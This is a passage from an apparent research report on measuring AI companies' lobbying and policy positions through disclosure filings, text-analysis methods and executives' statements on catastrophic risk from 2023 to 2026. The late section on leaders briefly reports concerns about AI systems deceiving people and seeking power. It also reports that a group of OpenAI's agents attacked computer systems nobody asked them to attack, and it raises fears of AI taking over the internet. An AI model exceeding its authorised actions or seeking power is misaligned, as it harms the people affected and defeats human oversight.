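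Repeating the same items under several codes inflates word counts. Three of the items mention export controls, and each appears under all three codes, so a search finds the phrase nine times. If a company entered the same items under a single code, the count would be three. Comparing Anthropic's count with OpenAI's would therefore mostly measure how the two companies fill in the form. Analysts should remove repeated items within a report before counting issues.

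The word "safety" is a particularly poor guide to what the companies lobbied on.

| Report | "Safety" in the issue fields | What the count misses or misreads |
|---|---|---|
| DLA Piper for OpenAI, Q4 2023 | 0 in the quoted description | The description has "safe development" |
| OpenAI, Q4 2025 | 0 | The topics are too broad to exclude safety |
| Anthropic, Q1 2026 | 2, or 1 without the repetition | Both are in the name of a "Kids Online Safety Package" |

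Searching Anthropic's whole report instead of just the issue fields would add a third match, because the company describes itself there as "an AI safety and research company". That description would match in every quarter that Anthropic kept it, whatever its lobbyists discussed. The search would also miss Anthropic's items on AI "reliability", "standards" and "user wellbeing", which may well concern safety.

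These three reports come from three different filers, so they cannot show a trend. To measure one, an analyst would need every in-house report from the same company, a fixed list of related words and a rule for handling repeated items. Press summaries cannot replace the filings because they may use different wording. Axios wrote that Anthropic lobbied on "AI safety standards" in the second quarter of 2026, but the company's report for the previous quarter used the phrase AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", so the word "safety" could be Anthropic's or the reporter's.

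### Counting lobbyists

Because lobbying reports do not divide spending by issue, some researchers count lobbyists instead. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists. In 2022, the total was 1,332, or 11%.

One count of lobbyists, based on the House's disclosure data, includes anyone with at least one report during the year that mentions artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres, variations of these terms, or a few others, such as "facial recognition". References to artificial intelligence accounted for 90% of the lobbyists counted in 2025.

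Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a keyword search misses some lobbying. A company that wrote "energy infrastructure", for example, may have been lobbying on data centres. The search can also overstate AI's importance, because a lobbyist who spent most of the year on taxes and mentioned AI once counts as much as one who worked on AI full-time. Some of the growth probably also comes from changes in labelling. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, the head of one lobbying firm said there is no such thing as an AI client, because "every client has AI embedded now".

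The report's second count is a better measure of activity. It counts each lobbyist once per client, so a person who works for five clients counts five times. AI lobbying grew from 1,672 of these lobbyist-client pairings in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Google had 45. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 31 organisations in the report's ranking, the last of which had 28.

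Public Citizen, which wants Congress to regulate AI, says in its report that the surge in lobbyists "effectively throttled" federal rules. The data cannot establish that, because they do not show what the lobbyists asked for. Corporate interests accounted for 82% of the pairings, but corporations disagree about AI. For example, the recording industry's trade association paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, and pressed for stronger copyright protection against AI developers.

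Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. This figure includes the full fee from any report that mentions AI, even if the client also paid for work on other issues. It excludes in-house reports, so it omits most of what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on lobbying.

### What the reports leave out

A trade association files under its own name, and its reports don't show which members wanted what. Members must include the lobbying share of their dues in their own totals, but the form doesn't list these payments separately. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which lobbied the White House in 2025. The coalition spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier. Adding that sum to its members' totals would count the lobbying share of their dues twice.

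The Act covers only federal lobbying. It does not cover the letters and meetings on California's SB 1047 and SB 53, or lobbying in Brussels, for which the EU has a separate register. But some companies' federal totals include state lobbying, because a company may calculate its spending using definitions from the tax code, and must then include state and local lobbying and campaigns to mobilise the public. Anthropic uses the Act's own definitions, which exclude these costs. Two companies with the same total may therefore have spent different amounts in Washington, so comparing totals requires checking which method each company ticked on the form.

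The Lobbying Disclosure Act does not count contacts with most career civil servants as lobbying. In the executive branch, it covers only the White House, political appointees and a few other senior groups. A lab could therefore discuss testing standards with NIST's technical staff without reporting the conversations.

Disclosures also mostly leave out advice from people who never contact an official. DLA Piper helped Altman prepare for his May 2023 hearing months before it registered as OpenAI's lobbyist. Bloomberg Government reports that TurbineOne, a defence company, pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for help with its message on AI. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so neither has to disclose the fees. Chief executives rarely appear by name because few meet the threshold of spending 20% of their time on lobbying. A registered company must still include the cost of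 their meetings with officials in its reported total.

Election spending appears in other records. Registered companies and their lobbyists report political contributions twice a year on Form LD-203. GAO estimated that 7% of these reports omitted at least one contribution. Executives who are not registered lobbyists do not file these reports. The largest gifts go to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

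Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Bloomberg Government. They are also among the biggest funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs the AI industry. The MAGA Inc. gift alone was about five times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying from 2023 to 2025. But the couple gave their own money, so the gift is evidence of their political choices, not of OpenAI's position on any policy instrument.

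## Text-analysis methods and what they found

Searching lobbying reports for "safety" mostly shows how each company fills in the form. The labs' filings, articles and research papers are longer and better suited to word counts, and nobody is likely to read 10,068 consultation responses closely. Researchers therefore count words from a list, look for the words that best distinguish two sets of texts, place texts along a single scale, or have a language model sort them into categories. The first three methods usually ignore word order.

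### Word lists

An analyst using a word list chooses words that stand for a concept, counts them in each text and divides by the text's length. The method assumes that a word means the same thing in every text, and that people use it more when they care more about the subject. Tech Brew (2025) counted words without dividing by length when it reported that OpenAI's 15-page submission on the AI Action Plan contained "freedom" 22 times.

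That count is fair evidence of how OpenAI framed its position, but the company used "freedom" for quite different requests. In the filing Lehane signed, "freedom to innovate" is the heading for preemption of state laws and "freedom to learn" the heading for copyright.

The count also depends on which forms of a word the analyst includes. OpenAI's filing contains "safety" three times, or six if "safe" and "safely" are included. One of the extra three is in the passage that comes closest to describing a duty on developers, who are to follow technical standards that "help keep AI safe for everyone". A longer list also matches more irrelevant passages, and even an exact match can mislead. The venture capital firm True Ventures asked the government for a "SAFETY Act for AI", which, according to Carvão and colleagues, was meant to limit liability.

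### OpenAI's vocabulary from 2015 to 2025

Wilfley and colleagues searched OpenAI's web articles and research publications for 75 concepts. Each concept groups several forms of a word, so "safe", "safety" and "safely" count together. Before counting, they used software to convert the text to lower case, reduce words to their dictionary forms and remove very common words. The table shows some of the yearly counts for the web articles.

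| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Policy | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| Responsible | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Alignment | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Governance | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| "Safe" as a share of nine main concepts | 33% | 45% | 51% | 48% |

(Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The last row compares "safe" with the total for the nine concepts to which the study gives most attention, including three that are not in the table.)

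The count for "safe" rose sixfold in 2023 and by almost 80% in 2024. These are raw counts, so part of the rise may be due to OpenAI writing more after the success of ChatGPT. The share in the last row roughly corrects for this. It suggests that OpenAI's language did shift towards safety in 2023 but changed little between then and July 2025.

OpenAI's positions on regulation moved differently. Its use of "safe" peaked in 2024, the year it opposed California's SB 1047, and was nearly as high in 2025, when it asked for purely voluntary testing. Using the word as a measure of support for safety rules would suggest that this support grew or held steady while OpenAI's position on mandatory testing softened. The two trends don't contradict each other, because most web articles are not addressed to governments, but the difference makes the count a poor substitute for reading the policy filings.

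The study also shows that a word's meaning can change within one company. OpenAI's web articles used "policy" 143 times in 2017, more than in any later year. At the time, OpenAI was publishing a lot of research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and a policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. By 2023 and 2024, the word mostly appeared in phrases like "usage policy". Wilfley and colleagues noticed the change because they also examined the two- and three-word phrases containing each term.

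They also read every web article that contained a form of "ethics". The article that used the word most announced that OpenAI had hired a chief compliance officer, and it used the word only because his job at Uber had been "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer". The yearly figures for "ethics" add up to 16, the number of articles containing the word, but five of those articles use it more than once. The researchers may have counted articles in the "ethics" row and mentions in the others, or left out forms such as "ethical". The difference is too small to affect the finding that OpenAI rarely used the word.

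OpenAI's own tags would have been a worse guide for choosing texts. The company tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used the word "ethics" in the body. It also changed the tag on its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety", so an analyst who chose texts by tag could get a different sample depending on when they collected it.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engaged in ethics-washing, or using ethical language to protect a reputation without accepting any real constraint. Their counts support only the narrower claim that safety and risk displaced ethics in OpenAI's public writing. To establish ethics-washing, researchers would have to compare the company's words with its conduct, which the study recommends as future work.

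### Weighted log-odds

An analyst who writes a word list decides in advance what to look for. The alternative is to compare two sets of texts and find the words that best distinguish them. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) tested several methods of doing this on US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000, and found that the obvious methods fail.

Subtracting one party's word counts from the other's makes "the" and "of" look like Republican words, because Republicans said more on the subject. Comparing proportions fixes that, but "to" then ranks as the most Democratic word, because very common words show the largest differences by chance. Ratios instead favour rare words. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby", which is informative, were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but the uninformative word "April" scored higher, at 7.4.

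Monroe and his co-authors recommend a measure that takes account of chance. It works as follows for a single word:

1. Count the word in each set of texts (y₁ and y₂) and count all the words in each set (n₁ and n₂).
2. Choose a prior, which is an imaginary stretch of ordinary text to add to both sets. It contains the word *a* times and has *A* words in all.
3. Calculate the difference in log-odds: δ = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]
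4. Estimate the variance of that difference: σ² ≈ 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)
5. Divide the difference by its standard error: z = δ / σ

The prior pulls every word towards "no difference", and it has the most effect on rare words because there is the least data on them. For the Senate speeches, Monroe and colleagues based the prior on how often senators used each word across many topics. With this prior, the most Republican words included "baby" and "procedure", and the most Democratic words included "woman" and "right", which matches how the parties argued about abortion at the time.

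In an invented example, a company uses "safety" 45 times in 7,500 words in 2023 and 12 times in 6,000 words in 2025. The prior has 5 uses in 1,000 words.

- 2023: (45 + 5) / (7,500 + 1,000 − 45 − 5) = 50 / 8,450 = 0.00592
- 2025: (12 + 5) / (6,000 + 1,000 − 12 − 5) = 17 / 6,983 = 0.00243
- Difference: δ = ln(0.00592 / 0.00243) = 0.89
- Variance: σ² ≈ 1/50 + 1/17 = 0.079, so σ = 0.28
- z = 0.89 / 0.28, or about 3.2

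A difference of 0.89 means that the odds of a given word being "safety" were 2.4 times as high in 2023. Without the prior, the ratio would have been 3.0. The z-score is well above 1.96, the usual cut-off for a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. That cut-off suits a word chosen beforehand, but an analyst who tests 2,000 words should expect about 100 to pass it by chance.

The calculation also treats each word as independent of the others, but writers often reuse words. Suppose 20 of the 45 uses in 2023 came from the company repeatedly naming one institute. Without those, the difference falls to about 0.4 and z to about 1.2, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

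Even a difference that remains after this check does not prove that the company softened its position. OpenAI's real 2025 filing uses "safety" when it suggests "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" to run a voluntary partnership. That mention raises the 2025 count and makes the company look slightly more concerned with safety, even though the proposal replaced required tests with optional ones. Anthropic's conditional request for required testing, made the same month, is firmer than anything in OpenAI's proposal, but the sentence doesn't contain the word "safety".

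Senators' use of words also changed with their political situation. On judicial nominations, the word "vote" was more typical of Democrats while Republicans were blocking President Clinton's nominees, and more typical of Republicans once Democrats were blocking President Bush's. Monroe and colleagues doubted that either party had adopted a new principle. Much of the change in the labs' vocabulary between 2023 and 2025 could have a similar cause, since control of the White House also changed parties in that period.

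### Placing texts on a single scale

Political scientists often want one number for each text, such as how far left or right a party's manifesto is. Michael Laver and his colleagues published a method called Wordscores for this in 2003. The analyst picks reference texts whose positions are already known and gives them values, for example +1 and −1. Each word then gets a score from its share of the words in the two texts:

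word score = (share in text 1 − share in text 2) / (share in text 1 + share in text 2)

In the invented example, "safety" made up 0.6% of the 2023 text and 0.2% of the 2025 text, so its score is (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2), or +0.5. The software places a new text by averaging the scores of its words, counting each word every time it occurs.

Monroe and colleagues point out that Wordscores doesn't account for chance. A word that appears once in one reference text and never in the other gets the maximum score of +1 or −1, twice the size of the score for "safety" in the example. When the software averages the scores, however, very common words have too much influence.

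The choice of reference texts is a bigger problem with the labs' texts. An analyst might set Altman's 2023 testimony at +1, for supporting regulation, and OpenAI's 2025 filing at −1. The scale would then also reflect every other difference in wording between the two texts. "Senator" would count as support for regulation, while "transmission" and "turbines" would count as opposition. Anthropic's 2025 filing would look hostile to regulation partly because it asks for a great deal of new electricity supply.

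Wordfish, which Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch introduced in 2008, needs no reference texts. It assumes that the expected count of a word in a text follows this equation:

ln(expected count) = text effect + word effect + (word weight × text position)

The text effect accounts for differences in text length, and the word effect accounts for some words being more common than others. The software searches for the weights and positions that best fit all the counts at once. The analyst then has to work out what the scale measures, usually by looking at the words at either end.

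Wordfish assumes that one underlying dimension explains most of the differences in wording, and the analyst has to assume that this dimension is policy position. The second assumption is reasonable when everyone is responding to the same proposal, as in Heike Klüver's study of the European consultation on car emissions. In the Action Plan submissions, the dimension could easily be subject matter instead, with companies that wrote about chips and power at one end and those that wrote about copyright at the other.

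Lists of the words with the most extreme weights can also look absurd. Monroe and colleagues mention one in which the word that best defined the German left was "pornographie". They add that this is probably only a problem of interpretation, because these words are often rare and have little effect on the parties' estimated positions.

The labs have written too few comparable texts for Wordfish. The software sets the average position to zero and the spread to a fixed value, so two texts analyzed on their own come out the same distance apart however similar they are. An analyst who compared just one OpenAI text from 2023 with one from 2025 would always find a shift of the same size.

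### Sorting texts with a language model

A language model can account for context, negation and word order. The analyst prompts the model with category definitions and a text, and asks for a label and a reason. This method assumes that the model applies the definitions consistently and that the categories separate the things the analyst wants to compare.

Carvão and colleagues used the method on all 10,068 published responses to the AI Action Plan RFI. They also read 45 of them closely, including those from sixteen large technology firms. These firms included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, hardware and software suppliers such as IBM, Dell and Adobe, and also Uber and the defence contractor Lockheed Martin.

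The researchers first compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models' labels matched about 99% of the time for respondent type and about 85% of the time for worldview. The researchers chose Gemini for the full analysis because it was much cheaper, and added rules and counterexamples to the prompt to reduce errors. Gemini had to name the respondent, assign it to "Big Tech", "Small Tech" or "Civil Society", choose a primary and a secondary worldview, and justify its choices in one sentence each.

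It also discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including "Please bring some data centers to Utah!", although that is arguably a policy request. This left 9,583 responses: 16 from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society, a group that included individuals, trade associations and large companies outside the technology sector. Gemini gave each response two worldview labels, except for 463 Civil Society responses that had no valid second label, for a total of 18,703 labels. Many of those 463 responses opposed AI outright, often on the grounds that it relies on stolen creative work.

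The table shows where the written discussion places the large firms. It names only eight of the sixteen.

| Worldview | Main emphasis, as defined in the prompt | Large firms named |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed, deregulation and competitiveness | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon |
| Responsible AI Advocate | Fairness, accountability and transparency | Microsoft, IBM, Intel, Google |
| Open AI Innovator | Open-source models and open data | Meta, IBM, Intel |
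| Safety Advocate | Long-term and catastrophic risks | Anthropic, Intel |
| Public Interest AI | Rights, equity and public welfare | None |
| National Security Hawk | AI as a strategic asset | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta |

Carvão and colleagues found that frontier labs and internet platforms tended to be accelerationist, while older suppliers of business technology more often presented themselves as responsible. The difference was partly one of tone, since IBM, in the responsible group, still preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory external audits. Venture capital investors were the most hostile to regulation. True Ventures, for example, called requirements to assess an algorithm's effects a "gut punch to startups".

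Some placements don't fit the definitions well. Intel appears among the safety advocates because it recommended security features in hardware and tools for tracing where data comes from, neither of which has much to do with catastrophic risk. Google appears among the responsible firms in one passage and among the accelerationists in another, where the subject is preemption. A company can combine both outlooks, but Google's two requests are more informative than either label.

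### What the prompt measured

The researchers published their full prompt, so others can see what each label means. One rule required Gemini to classify any comment as "National Security Hawk" if it stressed American leadership in AI "in the context of international competition, strategic advantage, or national interest". The rule specifically included talk of a global AI race or technological dominance.

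This rule classifies companies by how they framed their arguments. It labels both OpenAI and Anthropic as hawks because both wrote about keeping America ahead of China, although OpenAI wanted to relax chip controls for most countries and Anthropic wanted to tighten them. A company could partly meet the rule by repeating the government's phrase about "AI dominance" in its first paragraph.

Under another rule, Gemini could label these comments "Responsible AI Advocate" only if they clearly focused on fairness or ethics; discussing accountability or the governance of risks was not enough. If a company had asked for independent audits on grounds of accountability in 2023 and for the same audits to protect national security in 2025, it would have received different labels for the same position.

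The lists of typical phrases overlap too. "Compete with China" is listed as a sign of an accelerationist, but the model is supposed to label comments about competition with other countries as hawkish. "Containment" is on the lists for both safety advocates and hawks. The researchers told the model to look beyond key phrases and consider why a respondent used them, and allowing two labels per response makes the overlap less of a problem. Still, a second label does not show whether the respondent asked for a rule or for relief from one.

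Carvão and colleagues' results cover only one consultation, so they show how firms differed from one another in March 2025 but not whether any firm had changed since 2023. Running the same prompt on the responses to the Biden administration's 2023 request would not solve this problem, because the administration had asked about risks and civil rights instead of dominance. Gemini would probably classify fewer companies as hawks in the earlier set even if their positions had stayed the same.

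A prompt designed to measure positions would cover one policy instrument at a time. The model would classify the company as wanting the instrument to be mandatory, wanting it to be voluntary, rejecting it or not mentioning it, and would quote the supporting passage. The results would be closer to the hand-scored positions on licensing, testing and the other instruments, and a person could check each quotation in seconds.

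### Other readings of the same comments

Other researchers have analysed the same consultation, and their results depend on the unit of analysis they chose. IFP tagged individual recommendations, and one of the most common tags was "standards & regulation", which could cover a request to add a rule or to scrap one. IFP's more detailed summary shows what kind of change the recommendations favoured on some topics. For instance, most of the 194 recommendations on export controls were about making the controls stronger or more effective.

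The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, studied the 755 responses from organisations, while IFP used 721. Subtracting the 9,313 responses IFP counted as coming from individuals from the total leaves exactly 755, so IFP probably set aside another 34 as unlikely to contain substantive ideas. The IAPP compared the responses with the finished Action Plan and found that the plan followed them on data centres, AI education and cooperation between government and industry, but left out common requests for guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses.

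*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together. It found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, while individuals had written more about AI's effects on their lives. Topic modelling doesn't show whether people who write about the same topic agree. For example, artists who called AI training theft and companies that called it fair use would both contribute to a topic on copyright.

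The length of the responses affects any method that pools them. They ranged from a few words to more than 40,000, according to Meyers (2025), in *From Individual Voices to Collective Insight*, a post on a Microsoft blog. In a pooled word count, one response of 40,000 words carries as much weight as 400 responses of 100 words. Counting each response once avoids this, but then the public's short comments on copyright swamp everything else. (Microsoft had sent in a response of its own, so it was analysing a debate in which it had taken part.)

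The published texts may also differ from what people sent. NITRD, the federal office that collected the submissions, posted only those it considered responsive to the request, after trying to remove proprietary and copyrighted material.

### Checking a machine's coding

The basic check on a model's labels is to have people code a sample without seeing them, then compare the results. If the model matches the human codes on 85 of 100 passages, its true accuracy is probably between 78% and 92%, a range too wide to detect a small shift. Carvão and colleagues corrected a few labels by hand, but the two corrections they describe concern the type of respondent. In one, Gemini had treated a Microsoft engineer's personal comment as Microsoft's. They do not report a human-coded sample for the worldview labels, which are much harder to judge.

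Agreement between two models is weaker evidence, because both can make the same mistake. It also needs a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two coders, is calculated like this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About 97% of the responses that Carvão and colleagues kept came from Civil Society. Two coders who assigned the three respondent types at random in the final proportions would agree on about 95% of the responses. Corrected for this chance agreement, the models' 99% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.8, which is good but less impressive than 99% sounds.

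The 85% agreement on worldviews is harder to interpret, because the researchers do not explain what they counted as a match. Two coders who each picked two of the six worldviews at random would share at least one label 60% of the time, but would pick the same pair only 7% of the time. Kappa could therefore be about 0.6 if one shared label counted as a match, or above 0.8 if both labels had to be the same. The researchers also seem to have measured agreement before they revised the prompt, so the figure may not apply to the final labels.

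Readers can learn almost nothing about the labs from an average over thousands of responses, because even if the two models had disagreed on all sixteen large firms, overall agreement would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points. With so few filings, it makes more sense for people to code all of them and use a model as a second coder. Zhu's study of silent revisions to safety frameworks is a useful example because it reports agreement separately for each type of decision the coders made.

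Errors distort measurements of change most when they differ between years. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company makes ten requests for regulation in each of two years. A model detects nine of them in 2023, when the company writes plainly about licences, but only six in 2025, when it uses terms such as "partnership" and "front door". The measured number of requests would fall by a third, although the actual number stayed the same. An analyst can catch this only by checking the model's results against a human-coded sample from each year separately.

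A placebo comparison tests whether a method finds differences where there should be none. Monroe and colleagues used speeches in which senators congratulated sports teams from their home states, a subject the parties don't disagree about. Another version of their method, which sets most small differences to exactly zero, found only a few words with a slight partisan lean, such as "football" for the Republicans.

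Google could serve as a placebo for the labs, because it seems to have opposed licensing in both years. If a method shows Google softening on licensing about as much as OpenAI, it is probably measuring the difference between the two consultations. A simpler placebo is to randomly split one filing's paragraphs in half and compare the halves. Any "shift" between them shows how much noise the method produces.

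Testing for genre effects requires two types of text from the same company and year. If OpenAI's 2025 blog posts differ from its 2025 formal filings as much as its 2023 filings do, an apparent shift between years may come from the type of text. Monroe and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared female and male senators, because most of the women were Democrats. They limited the comparison to Democrats. An analyst of AI companies can likewise compare years within one genre. Essays signed by the same chief executive in several years are convenient for this because the author also stays the same.

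Methods that ignore word order mishandle negation. Carvão and colleagues quote a request by the software company ServiceNow for "voluntary—rather than compulsory—standards", which a word list would count as a mention of compulsory standards. Removing common words before the analysis can make this worse, because many standard lists of them include "not". Monroe and colleagues criticise the practice because it would also delete "her", which has obvious political content in a debate about abortion. Language models usually handle negation correctly, and an analyst can check this by adding or deleting "not" in some passages and seeing whether the label changes.

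Finally, the models available to classify the texts are often made by the companies under study. Carvão and colleagues compared a Google model with an OpenAI model, then had the Google model classify Google's own submission. They also let it use file names to identify the respondents. A model trained on news coverage that describes Anthropic as the safety-minded lab might label Anthropic's filing as safety-minded regardless of its content. Analysts can reduce this risk by removing names and dates, presenting the texts in random order, and comparing models from several companies to see whether any of them classifies its own maker's text more favorably than the others do.

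Using several models would not remove a bias that they all share. *DOCKET* (2026), a test of how well AI models give feedback on proposed federal rules, found that the models agreed most with comments from government and industry, whose writing style is most like their own. The models also spread their points almost evenly across a rule's provisions, whereas people concentrated on a few. Giving feedback is a different task from coding documents, but a model with the same tendencies might overestimate the substance of a polished corporate filing, or give a passing remark about testing the same weight as a company's main request.

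## How company leaders have spoken of catastrophic risk since 2023

Comparing statements that the same chief executive signed in different years holds the author constant, although leaders still adjust what they write to suit the occasion.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman's first Senate hearing. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

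Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed the extinction statement. So did Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and that no leader from Meta had signed. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) notes that Musk had not signed either.

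In March, Musk had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, which asked for much more, so his absence is not evidence that he thought the risk was small. Meta's absence is easier to interpret, because Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, later said that AI's present problems deserved full attention and that he was sceptical of futuristic predictions (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*).

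The statement is an unusually good baseline for comparison in one respect, because three heads of frontier labs signed the same wording. But it gives no probability or date and proposes no specific policy, so a signatory could later oppose every AI safety bill without contradicting it. Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and the new text avoided that dispute by not mentioning a pause.

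### Altman's remedy disappeared and came back

In "Planning for AGI and beyond", published on OpenAI's website in February 2023, Altman wrote that the company would act as if the risks of artificial general intelligence were existential. He added that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced developers might have to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power.

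In "The Gentle Singularity", an essay he posted on his own website in June 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI still wrote that there were serious safety issues and that developers had to solve the alignment problem. But he did not mention extinction, and he proposed no law, independent review or limit on computing power. Once developers had solved alignment, he wanted them to make superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, cheap and widely available. A month earlier, he had told senators that vetting models before release would be disastrous.

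Altman still wrote about risk in 2025, but he described it more mildly than in 2023 and no longer mentioned outside checks. Some of the difference may come from the type of text, because the 2023 essay explained his company's plans and the later one was a personal reflection.

In September 2026 Sam Altman again warned of catastrophe, writing on X that there were "two ways AI progress could go very badly", as quoted by Scribner (2026) in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. People could lose control of AI, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. By then OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, as Huamani (2026) reported in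 *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Eighteen months earlier it had asked the White House for a purely voluntary arrangement.

In his most recent proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The proposal is closer to Altman's 2023 idea of an agreed limit than to anything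 in his 2025 essay, but those gaps make it hard to score as a policy position.

### Amodei kept warning but asked for less in 2025

Amodei's April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability" is a good comparison for Altman's June 2025 essay because both men wrote for a general audience on their own websites. Amodei worried that AI systems might learn to deceive people and seek power, and that nobody understood how the systems worked well enough to check. He wanted developers to disclose their safety practices and the government to control chip exports. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%.

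Anthropic's March 2025 filing to the White House barely mentioned loss of control, but the company's chief executive wrote about the subject at length the following month. An analyst who read only the filing could wrongly conclude that the company's leaders had lost interest in it.

Disclosure was a weak remedy compared with the compulsory tests Amodei had proposed in 2023. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that measures such as transparency laws and export controls "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". By this account, he asked for less because of politics, not because he thought the danger had shrunk. He gave this explanation afterwards, but it is consistent with his 2025 warnings.

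Amodei also tried to separate himself from others who warned of disaster. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) criticised "doomerism", meaning the treatment of AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thought some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and had made a backlash inevitable.

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower progress. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a group of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with similar flaws could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan had three parts:

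- outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees at every frontier lab
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress in democratic countries
- an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments

He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. But in his testimony that July, he had been willing to accept a slowdown if strict standards caused one. The two views are compatible, since he was not defending delay for its own sake, but he was more open to slowing down in 2023 than the later essay suggests.

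In the sequel of 30 November, Amodei rejected the idea that AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the danger depends on what developers and governments do. This makes his 25% figure harder to use as a baseline, since a later, lower number could mean that he had become less worried about the technology or more confident in the response to it. He also proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. His 2023 testimony had centred on testing and auditing.

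### Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg

There is less material from the other leaders. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) looked for essays, opinion pieces and book chapters of at least 750 words published since 2017, and found none by Hassabis or Musk that qualified. Evidence of their views has to come from interviews, short posts and statements they have signed.

Hassabis said in 2023 that the world needed a body for AI similar to the UN's climate science panel, as Swoboda and colleagues report. Musk told an investment conference in October 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI going bad, two months after cautiously backing California's SB 1047. In social media posts, both men endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to Isaac (2026) in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

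Altman did the same, so the heads of four rival labs had agreed within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). A post supporting a slowdown does not commit its author to any part of Amodei's plan. Four days later, Huamani reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both made a more specific commitment, to admit embedded evaluators.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, moved slightly in the opposite direction from Altman between 2024 and 2025. In a July 2024 letter defending open models, he mentioned catastrophic scenarios but associated them with science fiction. He argued that open models should be safer because more people can examine them. A year later, in a short essay on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that the technology would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He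 did not ask for a safety law in either text.

| | 2023 | 2024–2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Extinction risk; no probability; independent review and possible limits on computing power | "Serious" safety issues; no probability; no rule proposed | Loss of control and concentrated power; no acceptable level of catastrophic risk; mandatory requirements and limits on capability |
| Amodei | Extinction risk; compulsory tests | Deception and power-seeking; 25%; disclosure and export controls | Loss of control; damage possible within 6 to 12 months; five-part legislation |
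| Hassabis | Extinction risk; an international scientific body | No matching text found | Slower pace |
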